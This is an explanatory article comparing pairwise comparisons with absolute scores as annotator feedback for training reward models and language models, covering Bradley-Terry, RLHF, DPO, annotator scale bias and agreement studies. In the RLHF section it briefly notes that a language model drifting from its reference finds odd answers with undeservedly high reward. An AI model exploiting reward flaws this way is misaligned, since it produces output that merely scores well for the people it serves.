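# Pairwise comparisons versus absolute scores for training AI models with few or varied annotators

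## What are pairwise comparisons and absolute scores, and how do models learn from them?

In one of the later stages of building a language model (an AI system that writes text in reply to a prompt), annotators judge how good the model's outputs are, and developers train it to write more of what the annotators liked. The annotators are usually people, but some projects use another model. Their judgements take two main forms. An absolute score, or rating, is a number or grade for one output on its own, such as 5 out of 7. A pairwise comparison records which of two outputs to the same prompt is better, and some annotation schemes also allow a tie.

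Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both absolute scores and pairwise comparisons for the same answers. One prompt asked for a fluent English description of a restaurant based on a few facts, including that it serves English food and charges high prices. The first answer described an "English-style" restaurant with a high price range. The second described an "English-speaking" restaurant with a range of prices. On a scale from 1 to 7, three annotators gave the first answer 5, 7 and 7, and the second answer received 4, 4 and 3, so the rounded averages were 6 and 4. Three other annotators compared the two answers side by side. Two chose the first, and one chose the second because it flowed better.

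The two methods agree on the winner here, but they do not always. Another prompt asked what the video game series Age of Empires is and supplied an encyclopedia-style passage to answer from. One answer condensed the passage, and the other copied it almost word for word. The condensed answer scored higher on average, 5 against 4, and one annotator gave the other answer a 2 because it was copied. But all three annotators who compared the answers directly preferred the copied one because it had more detail.

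Either kind of judgement can train a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number for the answer's quality. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that get high numbers. Direct preference methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the judgements. In the formulas below, r(y) is the number a reward model gives to an answer y, A is the answer the annotator preferred, and B is the other answer to the same prompt.

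### A reward model from scores

With scores in hand, the developer has an ordinary prediction problem. The usual starting point is an existing language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. For each answer y with human score s, training reduces the squared error:

loss = (r(y) − s)²

If the annotators scored an answer 6 and the reward model predicts 5.2, the loss is 0.64, and training nudges the prediction upward. Bansal and colleagues first rescaled their scores to run from 0 to 1, while Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, used helpfulness scores from 0 to 4.

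The simplest way to use the trained reward model is best-of-n, in which the language model writes n answers, the reward model scores them all, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. Bansal and colleagues used n = 64. The alternative is reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself and works the same way whether the reward model was trained on scores or comparisons.

The scores from a reward model of this kind have the same meaning as the scale it was trained on. In Wang and colleagues' data, 4 means perfectly helpful and 0 means not helpful, and the trained model's scores mostly stay in that range. A developer can therefore set a threshold and discard any answer that scores below it, without comparing it to another answer.

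### A reward model from comparisons

A comparison contains no number to predict, so the developer needs an assumption that links hidden qualities to visible choices. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function, σ, turns any number into a probability. Equal qualities give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 4 gives 98%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates how likely one is to beat the other.

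Training looks for rewards that make the annotators' actual choices probable. For one comparison the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the annotator made:

loss = −log σ(r(A) − r(B))

Suppose the reward model gives the preferred answer 1.2 and the other 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the predicted probability of the annotator's choice is 0.69 and the loss is 0.37. Had the annotator chosen the other answer, the predicted probability of that choice would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences.

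This loss has no place for a tie, and it ignores any degree of preference the annotator reports. Bansal and colleagues simply dropped their ties before training. Meta's team collected four grades of preference for its Llama 3 models, from "marginally better" to "significantly better", then merged the top two grades and discarded the rest, as Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, point out. Their own repair replaces the yes-or-no label with a number Z between 0 and 1:

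loss = −Z log σ(r(A) − r(B)) − (1 − Z) log σ(r(B) − r(A))

A clear win for A sets Z to 1, which gives the plain loss. A tie sets Z to 0.5, which pulls the two rewards together. For "slightly better" they suggest 0.75, and they would tell annotators that the phrase means three quarters of the population would prefer A. Wang and colleagues use a cruder method, multiplying the plain loss by 1, 2 or 3 depending on whether the annotator called the winner slightly better, better or much better.

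Wang and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward model by training both from the same 70-billion-parameter model, using scores and comparisons for the same prompts and answers. They measured the results on RewardBench, a benchmark that checks how often a reward model puts the better of two answers first. The best score-trained model reached 93.0. The best model trained from scratch on comparisons reached 92.7 with the weighted loss, while the plain Bradley-Terry loss gave 91.5. So for good data the format hardly mattered, as long as the loss used everything the annotators had reported. The test is weaker evidence about varied annotators, because the team first removed from the comparison data the tenth of tasks on which annotators differed most and the 22% of samples whose average preference rounded to zero.

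### What a comparison leaves open

The Bradley-Terry formula contains only the difference r(A) − r(B), so adding 10 to both rewards doesn't change the predicted probability of choosing A. The predictions also stay the same if a different constant is added for each prompt. Comparisons therefore determine the qualities of answers only up to an added constant per prompt.

The gap between the rewards for two answers to the same prompt is meaningful, because it corresponds to a definite probability that one is preferred to the other. But if an answer about tax law gets a reward of 3 and a poem gets 2, that doesn't show the tax answer is better. A reward of 3 doesn't show that an answer is good either, since both answers in a pair may have been terrible. Zero is also arbitrary, which is why Christiano and colleagues shift their rewards to average zero. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the final comparison-trained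 model's rewards ran from −33.50 to 2.654 on benchmark answers.

The missing constant does not matter for improving a language model. The model chooses among answers to the same prompt, and adding the same constant to all their scores cannot affect the choice.

### The reinforcement learning step

The best-known pipeline, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a reward model and then uses it to train the language model. The language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, often proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more likely.

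Left alone, this process drifts. The reward model is reliable only for text like the text it learned from, and a language model that strays far enough will find strange answers with undeservedly high rewards. Developers therefore charge for straying. They keep a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model, and subtract a penalty from each reward. Write π(y) for the probability that the model in training gives to answer y, and π_ref(y) for the probability under the reference model. The quantity to maximize, on average over the model's own answers, is:

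r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

The averaged log-ratio is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The positive number β sets how heavily this divergence is penalized. A large β keeps the model close to where it started, while a small one lets it move further to increase its reward. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports that the further a model was allowed to move, the higher its reward rose and the less natural its text became.

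### Direct preference optimization

RLHF is cumbersome because it involves training more than one large model and generating new text throughout, and reinforcement learning can be unstable. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed that the penalized problem above has an exact solution in theory, which lets a developer train on comparisons with one simple loss. Their method, DPO, has become the most widely used direct preference method, according to *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025).

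The derivation starts from the question of which model would maximize the penalized reward if the rewards were known. The answer is the reference model with every probability reweighted by reward:

π_best(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to 1. Substituting π_best into the objective turns it into β log Z minus β times the divergence between π and π_best. The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when π equals π_best, so π_best is the best possible model.

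The formula also shows that a smaller β makes the best model favour higher-reward answers more strongly. If the reference model gives two answers equal probability and their rewards differ by 1, the best model favours the better answer by about 2.7 to 1 at β = 1 and by about 22,000 to 1 at β = 0.1.

As it stands the formula is of little practical use, because computing Z would require a sum over every answer the model could possibly write. But the formula can run backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the model:

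r(y) = β log(π_best(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z

The troublesome last term depends on the prompt and not on the answer. It is a constant per prompt, the very thing that comparisons cannot detect. Put this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula for A and for B, and the two copies of β log Z cancel. What remains contains only probabilities that a computer can read off the two models. Replace the unknown π_best with the model in training, take the negative logarithm as before, and the result is the DPO loss:

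loss = −log σ( β log(π(A) / π_ref(A)) − β log(π(B) / π_ref(B)) )

In effect, the language model serves as its own reward model. Its implicit reward for an answer is β times the log-ratio, which measures how much more probable the answer has become since training began. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, this form can represent any reward that fits the Bradley-Terry model, up to a constant for each prompt.

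Here is the calculation for one pair, using made-up numbers. The log-probability of a whole answer is a large negative number because it is the sum of the log-probabilities of all its words.

| | Log-probability, reference model | Log-probability, model in training | Log-ratio | Times β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer A | −42.0 | −40.0 | +2.0 | +0.2 |
| Rejected answer B | −45.0 | −48.0 | −3.0 | −0.3 |

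The difference between the implicit rewards is 0.5. The logistic function turns that into a probability of 0.62 that the annotator prefers A, so the loss is 0.47. If the annotator had preferred B, the loss would be 0.97. At the start of training, both log-ratios are zero, so the predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69 for every pair.

Each training step raises the probability of A and lowers that of B, with a weight that depends on how wrong the model is about the pair. In the example, the weight is 0.38, down from 0.5 at the start, and it shrinks towards zero once the model separates the two answers confidently. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weight. The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so it would also be 0.47 if both answers had become less probable, with log-ratios of −1 for A and −6 for B.

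The original DPO experiments used models of up to 6 billion parameters. When GPT-4 judged summaries of forum posts, DPO's beat the human-written ones about 61% of the time and PPO's about 57%. Wang and colleagues later trained a 70-billion-parameter model on their roughly 7,000 comparisons, and none of three DPO variants outperformed PPO or REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm, on any of three tests. They attribute this to the fact that reinforcement learning rewards new answers the model writes during training, whereas DPO trains it only on the fixed pairs.

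### How comparisons became the usual choice

The preference for comparisons predates DPO and came from practical experience. Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari players by showing people pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and asking which was better. They chose comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently. They also tested both formats with a program in place of the human. Learning from comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, while neither format won consistently on the Atari games. Because the program made no errors, that result reflects how hard the scores were to fit, not how consistent people are. Two years later, Ziegler and colleagues applied the approach to language models, asking people to pick the best of four texts. In early trials, their annotators had struggled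 to make fine, consistent distinctions with absolute scores. Both papers base their claims about human consistency on the researchers' own experience and report no measurements of it. Researchers kept using comparisons, and the Bradley-Terry loss is now the default for reward models that learn from them, according to *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026). In *Lecture 8* of a 2026 course on RLHF, Lambert reports that almost everyone trains on pairwise choices and keeps scores as extra data, though some products collect only a thumbs up or down on a single answer.

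### Few labels, few people, different preferences

Developers outside the largest companies often have less human judgement than they would like, and the shortage can take quite different forms. For example, a hospital might want a model to draft letters to patients.

If fifty of its doctors supply a total of 200 comparisons, the hospital has few labels, and chance strongly affects what the model learns. More comparisons will bring the estimate closer to the doctors' standard if they share one and the Bradley-Terry assumption roughly holds.

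A dataset of 50,000 comparisons from three doctors has many labels but few annotators. A model can learn those three doctors' preferences very precisely from it, including their quirks. But the hospital could not learn what its other doctors want by collecting another 50,000 comparisons from the same three.

The hospital might also collect 50,000 comparisons from hundreds of doctors, half of whom want short letters and half long ones. Neither labels nor people are scarce here, but the doctors have different preferences, so they would still disagree if they judged the same letters again. Shirali and colleagues stress that both RLHF and DPO, in their standard forms, assume that one reward function represents everyone's preferences. When that assumption is false, a single Bradley-Terry model cannot in general describe the population, even with unlimited data.

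For example, suppose half the annotators see a quality gap of 4 between letters A and B and another gap of 4 between B and C, while the other half have no preference. Across the whole group, A beats B 74% of the time, and B beats C 74% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model that fits both figures predicts that A beats C 89% of the time. The true figure is 75%, because the half with no preference still choose at random.

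Hospitals and phone users may be unwilling or unable to share their data for privacy reasons. In federated learning, the data stay with each participant, or client, and only model updates go to a server. A client may be a single person with a few dozen comparisons, and that person's preferences may differ from those of other clients.

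## Why do annotators give the same output different scores?

The three people who scored the first restaurant description gave it 5, 7 and 7. The person who gave it a 5 may have liked it less than the others did, or all three may have liked it equally and that person saves 7 for something perfect. A developer can't tell which from the scores alone, but would want to keep real disagreements about the description and remove differences in how people use the scale.

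A scale from 1 to 7 has no natural unit. To score one text, a rater has to compare it with an imagined standard, as *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* (2025) points out, and each rater supplies their own. *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation* (Knowles and Lo, 2024) shows the effect in data from a 2022 translation contest. Annotators scored the same set of up to 100 sentences, in the same order, on a slider from 0 to 100 with written descriptions at four points. Among the English–Japanese annotators, one never went below 52, although most of the others gave some scores under 25. Another put most scores at the two ends of the scale. A third gave 98 of the 100 scores close to the slider marks at 100, 67 and 33. One annotator used only scores from 83 to 87.

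Language models used as annotators also differ from people in severity. *Rating the Raters* (2026) placed both on the same scale for judging hate speech, and every model flagged comments more readily than the median person.

The same person's scores can also change as they tire or get used to the task. Some of the 2022 sets repeated a few sentences, and for most annotators the typical gap between first and second scores was within 5 points, but for some it was as large as 29. Annotators also tended to score a sentence slightly lower the second time if they had just seen worse translations of the sentences before it.

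Annotators also judge outputs by different standards. One may care most about accuracy, another about style or length. In the Age of Empires example, one person gave an answer a 2 because it was copied, while others evidently minded the copying less. Knowles and Lo add that a translation that is perfect in one dialect may be wrong in another.

### A simple model of scale use

The scale habits, though not the differences in what people value, fit into one line. For annotator j:

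score = a_j + b_j × quality + noise

The offset a_j is the annotator's leniency. The stretch b_j is how much their scores change when quality changes by one point, and the noise covers mistakes and moods. An annotator who never scores below 52 has a large a_j and probably a small b_j.

Take two outputs, A with true quality 3 and B with true quality 4. Everyone agrees that B is better. One annotator is lenient and adds 1, and the other is harsh and subtracts 1. For simplicity, there is no noise and both annotators have a stretch of 1.

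| | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient annotator | 4 | 5 |
| Harsh annotator | 2 | 3 |

If the lenient annotator happens to score A and the harsh one B, then A gets 4 and B gets 3. The worse output wins, although nobody prefers it. If either person compares the two, B wins. The reason is that one person's offset applies to both outputs and drops out of the difference:

(a_j + b_j × 4) − (a_j + b_j × 3) = b_j

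The stretch remains, but it can't reverse the order as long as it is positive. Neither can any other rule that gives better outputs higher numbers, even if it spaces them unevenly. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) lists inflated scoring, cautious scoring and biases that change over time among the problems that comparisons avoid. A bias that changes slowly does no harm if it is nearly the same when the annotator judges each of the two outputs.

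An annotator's tendency to score high or low cancels out in a comparison because the same person judges both outputs, so a developer who has one annotator's scores for both can get the same benefit by subtracting them. A direct comparison can provide a little more information, because an annotator who gives nearly everything an 85 still has to pick a winner.

Averaging scores from many people also solves the problem, without any comparison. If half the annotators in a large pool add 1 and half subtract 1, and a separate random group scores each output, the averages put A above B 25% of the time with one person per output. This falls to 11% with three people and to less than one in a billion with 100.

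That remedy requires more annotators, not just more scores. If a project has only three annotators, two of them a point too lenient and one a point too harsh, their average offset will be a third of a point even after 50,000 scores. This doesn't change the ranking if all three score every output. But if the harsh annotator gets most of the long answers, a reward model trained on the scores will learn that long answers are worse, and more data collected the same way will make it more confident in that error.

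### What comparing does not cancel

If the lenient annotator prefers short letters and the harsh one prefers long ones, they will choose different winners, and rescaling their scores cannot make them agree.

Comparing can't help an annotator who isn't reading, either. *Continuous Measurement Scales in Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Graham, Baldwin and colleagues, 2013) tested workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, by hiding damaged copies of sentences among the translations and repeating other sentences unchanged. A reliable worker's scores should drop for the damaged copies by clearly more than they vary between identical sentences. Only 13% of workers passed a strict statistical test of this, and 36% passed a looser one. Even people acting in good faith differ greatly in care. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), two groups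 worked under nearly identical instructions, but the group with stricter qualification requirements spent about two and a half minutes on each segment, while the other spent 34 seconds. The slower group found five times as many errors. Fast readers would presumably miss many of the same errors when comparing.

Showing outputs side by side can also add a bias that single scores don't have, because a judge may favour whichever output comes first. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) lists position and order effects among the known faults of language-model judges. Randomizing the order balances this bias over many comparisons but doesn't remove it from individual ones.

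### Thurstone's law

The psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), started from the observation that one person comparing the same two things on different occasions doesn't always give the same answer. He supposed that a specimen of handwriting, say, produces an impression of quality that fluctuates around a typical value, and that the person picks whichever specimen makes the better impression at that moment. His law turns the share of wins into a distance:

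S_A − S_B = x · √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2rσ_Aσ_B)

S_A and S_B are the typical impressions, and σ_A and σ_B measure how widely they fluctuate. The number x comes from the normal curve and is 0 if A wins half the time and 1 if it wins 84% of the time. The correlation between the two fluctuations within one judgement is r. In the simplest case, where σ_A equals σ_B and r is zero, a specimen that is better by one σ wins 76% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model has the same form but uses the logistic function instead of the normal curve.

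The correlation r describes the effect of mood. Thurstone noted that someone in a generous mood sees more excellence in both specimens, so the two impressions rise together and the difference between them varies less. If r is 0.5, an annotator picks the better specimen 84% of the time instead of 76% for the same gap in quality. Contrast has the opposite effect. An unusually fine specimen can make its neighbour look worse, which makes r negative and exaggerates the distance between them.

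Thurstone wrote the law for a single observer who repeats each comparison many times. To apply it to a group, he had to assume that the group was not "split in some curious way" by prejudices for or against particular features. The hospital where half the doctors prefer short letters and half prefer long ones breaks that assumption.

### Are all judgements relative?

Stewart, Brown and Chater, in *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* (2005), tried to explain why judging one thing at a time is hard. In the experiments they review, a person hears one tone from a numbered set, gives its number and then usually learns the right answer. People can easily tell neighbouring tones apart, yet they can name only about five pitches without error. For saltiness the limit is about three levels. Spacing the tones further apart hardly helps, which suggests that the limit doesn't come from hearing.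 Answers are also biased towards the previous item and, more weakly, away from earlier ones.

Their explanation is that people judge the step from the previous tone and add it to that tone's number, rather than relying on a lasting memory of how each tone sounds. If the last tone was a 4 and this one seems two steps higher, a listener would say 6. Traces of earlier steps distort the estimate, which makes answers lean towards and away from recent items. One experiment mixed pure tones with hisses at eight loudness levels. When the type of sound switched, the previous item influenced the answer less, and accuracy fell. If people were judging loudness absolutely and the previous sound only biased them, weakening its influence should have made them more accurate.

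Stewart and colleagues mention evidence against their own view. When experimenters changed the overall loudness of the sounds from day to day, answers leaned towards the previous day's numbering, so some memory of absolute loudness lasts at least a day. Brown, Marley and Lacouture, in *Is absolute identification always relative?* (2007), objected that the model predicts people's choices but not how long they take. They also found that people were more accurate after large jumps, which the model seemed unable to predict without making its other predictions worse. Stewart, in *Absolute Identification Is Relative*, replied that with better estimates the model does predict this effect, but makes it too small.

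Unevenly spaced items pose another difficulty for relative judgement, because knowing the size of one step is no longer enough. Stewart and Matthews (2009), in *Relative judgment and knowledge of the category structure*, accepted that people then need long-term knowledge of the set, but argued that this knowledge need not link each magnitude directly to a label. Guest, Adelman and Kent, in *Relative judgement is relatively difficult*, asked people to judge the size of the jump between successive lines. People did this badly, and their accuracy followed a different pattern from their accuracy at naming lines. The pattern was much closer to naming when they matched a line to one of eight visible lines, which suggests that people name lines by comparing them with stored examples. Guest and colleagues conclude that people don't name single items by relative judgement, but they call the matter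 contentious and say the evidence before their experiments leaned only slightly towards that view.

Both sides accept that people are much worse at labelling single items than at telling two apart, and that recent items influence their answers. For annotation, these facts matter more than the dispute. The limit of five doesn't transfer directly to text, which varies in many ways at once, while loudness varies in only one. But annotators are at a disadvantage because, unlike these volunteers, they usually don't learn the right score after each item.

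### Repairing the scores

The simplest fix is centring, which subtracts each annotator's average from their scores to remove the offset. Standardizing also divides by the annotator's standard deviation, which removes the stretch. An 87 from someone who averages 85 with a standard deviation of 1 becomes +2, while an 87 from someone who averages 60 with a standard deviation of 27 becomes +1. Graham and colleagues filtered out unreliable workers and standardized the remaining scores, and agreement between annotators rose by up to 0.144 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Standardizing can't change the shape of someone's scores, so if an annotator mostly uses the two extremes, their standardized scores will still cluster around two values.

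Both corrections need many scores per annotator to estimate the average accurately. If the outputs themselves vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, an average of 100 scores gives the annotator's offset to within about 0.1, but an average of four is typically off by 0.5. If the real offset is smaller than 0.5, subtracting that four-score average adds more error than it removes. With a single score, centring always returns zero, so the information in the score is lost. John Langford, who chaired the programme of a large machine learning conference in 2012, tried normalizing reviewers' scores and found it "significantly harmful".

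An annotator's average score also depends on which outputs they happened to rate. Someone who was given poor outputs looks harsh, and centring then makes those outputs look better than they are. In simulations based on real translation data, *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT* (Knowles, 2021) found that unusually good or bad systems in the sample could change the final ranking.

A shared calibration set avoids this problem. *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs* (2022) describes one with 1,000 translation pairs that already had consensus scores. If evaluators score the set too high, their other scores are lowered. But calibration adds work. In the 2022 contest, annotators scored 100 calibration items on top of a median of 3,600 others for English–Chinese and 800 for English–Japanese. With a set that size, a phone user who supplies a few dozen judgements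 would have to score more calibration items than ordinary ones.

To reduce disagreement, researchers can give annotators a rubric that defines each grade, and example answers for each grade, before scoring starts. With an example of a 3, annotators do something like comparing each output with a shared standard. A rubric can also set how much accuracy and style should count, provided annotators can judge them separately. Often they can't fully do this, and one good or bad impression affects all the grades, which *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) calls halo. Rubrics and examples also depend on annotators having stable judgements. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) recommends calibrating only against measures on which human annotators reproduce each other's scores.

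When a correction does work, comparisons may add little. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms*, language models that compared academic papers matched human scores better than models that rated each paper separately, but this advantage disappeared once the researchers corrected for where each method's scores fell on the scale.

### When nobody knows how the scales differ

Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, drop the straight-line model. They assume only that each reviewer gives better items higher scores, even if an adversary chose the scale. Many researchers had concluded that only each reviewer's own ranking is usable in such scores. If two reviewers each score a different output, neither provides a ranking, and guessing at random which output is better would seem to be the only option.

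Wang and Shah prove that no fixed rule beats the coin toss in every case. In the example above, choosing the higher score is right when the lenient annotator gets B and wrong when that annotator gets A, so it succeeds half the time. But a rule that includes some chance does better. If d is the gap between the two scores, it picks the higher-scored output with this probability:

½ × (1 + d / (1 + d))

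When the lenient annotator has A, A leads 4 to 3 and the rule picks B 25% of the time. When the lenient annotator has B, B leads 5 to 2 and the rule picks it 87.5% of the time. On average, the rule picks B 56% of the time. This average is above 50% for any pair of increasing scales because B's leads in the two assignments always add up to a positive number. If B trails in one assignment, it must lead by more in the other, and the rule picks the higher-scored output more often when the gap is larger.

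Averaging does not offer the same guarantee. However many reviewers there are, the mean and the median are no better than guessing in some cases, because each added reviewer has their own unknown scale. For instance, one extremely generous reviewer can determine which output has the higher mean. The calculation with 100 annotators avoided this problem only because it limited every offset to one point.

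So scores contain some information beyond the order, even under the worst assumptions, but it is hard to extract. When both reviewers are perfectly calibrated, choosing the higher score is never wrong, while in Wang and Shah's simulation the randomized rule removed only about a quarter of the errors made by a coin toss. Wang and Shah also have careful work such as peer review in mind, because crowd workers who spend little time on each question may give scores that contradict their own rankings.

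## How much more consistent are comparisons in practice?

Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because people seemed to find them easier. Shah and colleagues had measured the difference between comparisons and scores three years earlier. They posted seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk and gave each one to 100 workers. They randomly assigned each worker either to give a number for every item or to see the items in pairs and pick the one with the higher number.

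Five tasks had correct answers: the share of a box that a circle fills, the number of misspelled words in a paragraph, the age of a person in a photograph, the distance between two American cities and the frequency of a piano note. In the other two, workers gave their opinions of advertising taglines for a product and of the relevance of images to the search term "Internet".

To compare the two groups, Shah and colleagues turned the scores into orderings. They treated a worker's guesses of 30 for one photograph and 40 for the next as a judgement that the second person was older. They counted a tie as half an error, because a coin toss would be wrong half the time. For taglines and relevance, "error" means the share of answers on which workers disagreed.

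| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle areas | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| City distances | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Search relevance | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |

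Comparisons did better on all seven tasks, but by very different amounts. Workers who compared distances ordered them correctly 83% of the time, while those who estimated distances did barely better than guessing, which would give an error of 50%. The two-point gap on taglines may be due to chance, since each group had only about 50 workers. The table does not show that one comparison is faster than one score, because the times cover a whole set of items and workers may give fewer answers when the items come in pairs.

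Leniency can't explain these gaps, because each ordering comes from a single worker's scores. Since direct comparisons were more accurate than orderings computed from scores, Shah and colleagues conclude that people probably don't compare two items by scoring each one in their heads and picking the higher score. If they did, ordering their written scores should work just as well as asking them to compare, because no manipulation of data can add information about the truth (a theorem called the data processing inequality).

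Rounding weakens the argument a little. Someone who thinks one man is 41 and another 43 may write 40 for both, and the tie counts as half an error even though they had the two men in the right order. But nearly nine in ten pairs would have to be ties for rounding to explain the whole gap for distances.

Shah and colleagues also checked whether comparisons keep their advantage when a developer pools several people's answers. For three of the tasks, they drew five workers at random from each group, estimated every item's value from the pooled answers, and repeated this 100 times. Comparisons gave the better ranking in all three tasks. For distances, Kendall's tau (a rank correlation that is 1 for a perfect order and 0 for no relation) was 0.55 with comparisons and 0.09 with scores. But comparisons didn't always give more accurate estimates of the values. For spelling mistakes, where single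 comparisons had been only slightly more accurate, the average squared error was 0.36 with comparisons and 0.35 with scores. A score can carry more detail than a comparison, so a small gain in accuracy doesn't always make up for the lost detail.

### Measuring agreement fairly

Most annotation has no true answer to check against, so researchers measure how often annotators agree. Raw agreement rates depend on the number of options. Two people guessing at random agree half the time on a two-way choice, but only one time in seven on a seven-point scale. So 60% agreement is only slightly above chance on a two-way choice but far above it on a seven-point scale.

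Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If annotators use all the options equally often, 60% agreement gives a kappa of 0.20 for a two-way choice and 0.53 for a seven-point scale. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha also correct for chance agreement, and they can be used with more than two annotators.

Even after this correction, figures from different formats are hard to compare, because near misses are possible on a rating scale but not in a two-way choice. Plain kappa gives no credit for near misses, so a 6 and a 7 count as the same disagreement as a 1 and a 7. Weighted versions give partial credit, but the result then depends on the weights. In *Beyond Training* (2026), two raters' judgements of the same seven items on a four-point scale give a kappa of 0.53, 0.63 or 0.74, depending on the weighting.

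Kappa also behaves oddly when one answer dominates. *Interrater agreement statistics under the two-rater dichotomous-response case with correlated decisions* (2024) lists this among the common criticisms of kappa. If two annotators each choose the first output 95% of the time, they agree on 90.5% of pairs by chance, so actual agreement of 92% gives a kappa of only 0.16.

Some coefficients describe individuals and others describe an average of several people, which is more reliable. *PsyAgent* (2026), a study of simulated personalities in dialogue, gives 0.59 for ratings of openness and 0.52 for preferences between dialogues. The 0.59 is the reliability of the raters' average, however, and with three raters it corresponds to about 0.32 for one person.

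A fair test needs the same people to score the same items and compare them in pairs. The researcher then converts each person's scores into choices on the pairs that person also compared, handles ties the same way in both sets of choices, and applies the same measure of consistency to both. The researcher can instead turn both kinds of judgement into rankings and measure how similar the rankings are.

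### Fifteen experts and 150 paintings

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*. Their dataset, PPAINT, contains 150 Chinese paintings, split equally among flowers and birds, landscapes, and figures. Five specialists from fine-arts academies judged each category on brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality.

The experts first scored every painting from 1 to 5 on each quality. To help them score consistently, Zhao and colleagues gave them a written description of each grade and let them look at reference paintings for the score levels at any time. After two days' rest, the same experts compared 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs in their category, choosing A, B or a tie.

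Scoring habits still varied widely. The experts' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and 1s and 5s made up between 10% and 81% of each expert's scores. Different experts scored different categories of painting, so some of this variation may come from the paintings themselves. The experts also differed in how often they called ties when comparing paintings. Some never did, while one did so for about a quarter of the pairs, and those who called more ties tended to agree less with the group.

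| Measure, averaged over categories and qualities | Comparisons | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the five experts' rankings (Kendall's W) | 0.795 | 0.697 |
| Correlation between rankings from two halves of the panel | 0.836 | 0.757 |
| Good, medium and poor paintings in the right order | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Pairs that an expert orders as the group does | 0.787 | 0.694 |
| Agreement on the same 612 pairs (Fleiss' kappa) | 0.373 | 0.306 |
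| Pairs on which all five experts agree | 42.4% | 28.7% |

Kendall's W measures agreement between rankings, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. Zhao and colleagues used Elo ratings to turn each expert's comparisons into a ranking. Each win raises a painting's rating and lowers its opponent's, with larger changes when the result is unexpected. Comparisons gave a higher W than scores in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and quality, and scores had a negligible lead in the other. The test with good, medium and poor paintings is useful because experts could agree simply because they share a bias. A separate discussion among experts set the three tiers, so the test still relies on expert opinion.

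W differs partly because the experts made 45,900 comparisons but gave only 3,750 scores. For each quality, an expert scored a painting once but compared it with about 24 others, so mistakes in the comparisons had far more chance to average out. A five-point scale also leaves many of the 50 paintings tied.

Zhao and colleagues therefore added two controls. In one, they equalized the number of judgements by converting each expert's scores into A, B or a tie on the same 612 pairs. This is the fairest test in the study because it compares single judgements. Comparisons still had a kappa 0.07 higher and were ahead in 12 of the 15 combinations. The conversion also shows that raw rates can exaggerate the advantage of comparisons. All five experts agreed on 42.4% of pairs but gave identical scores to only 5.7% of paintings, a ratio of about seven, which fell to about one and a half after the scores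 were converted.

Zhao and colleagues also controlled for the number of annotators. They took smaller panels from the five experts and measured how closely each panel's ranking matched the ranking all five produced using the same method. With one expert, the correlation was 0.860 for comparisons and 0.791 for scores. With three experts, it was 0.947 for comparisons and 0.910 for scores.

Neither control equalizes the time spent. The comparisons took about 108 hours in total and the scores about 7. On average, three experts needed a combined 1.4 hours to score a whole category, while one expert needed 7.2 hours to compare it. Yet the three scorers agreed more closely with their full panel (a correlation of 0.910) than the single comparer did with theirs (0.860). These correlations measure stability rather than accuracy, but they suggest that a project with enough people may do better to collect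 more scores, which a project with only one expert can't do.

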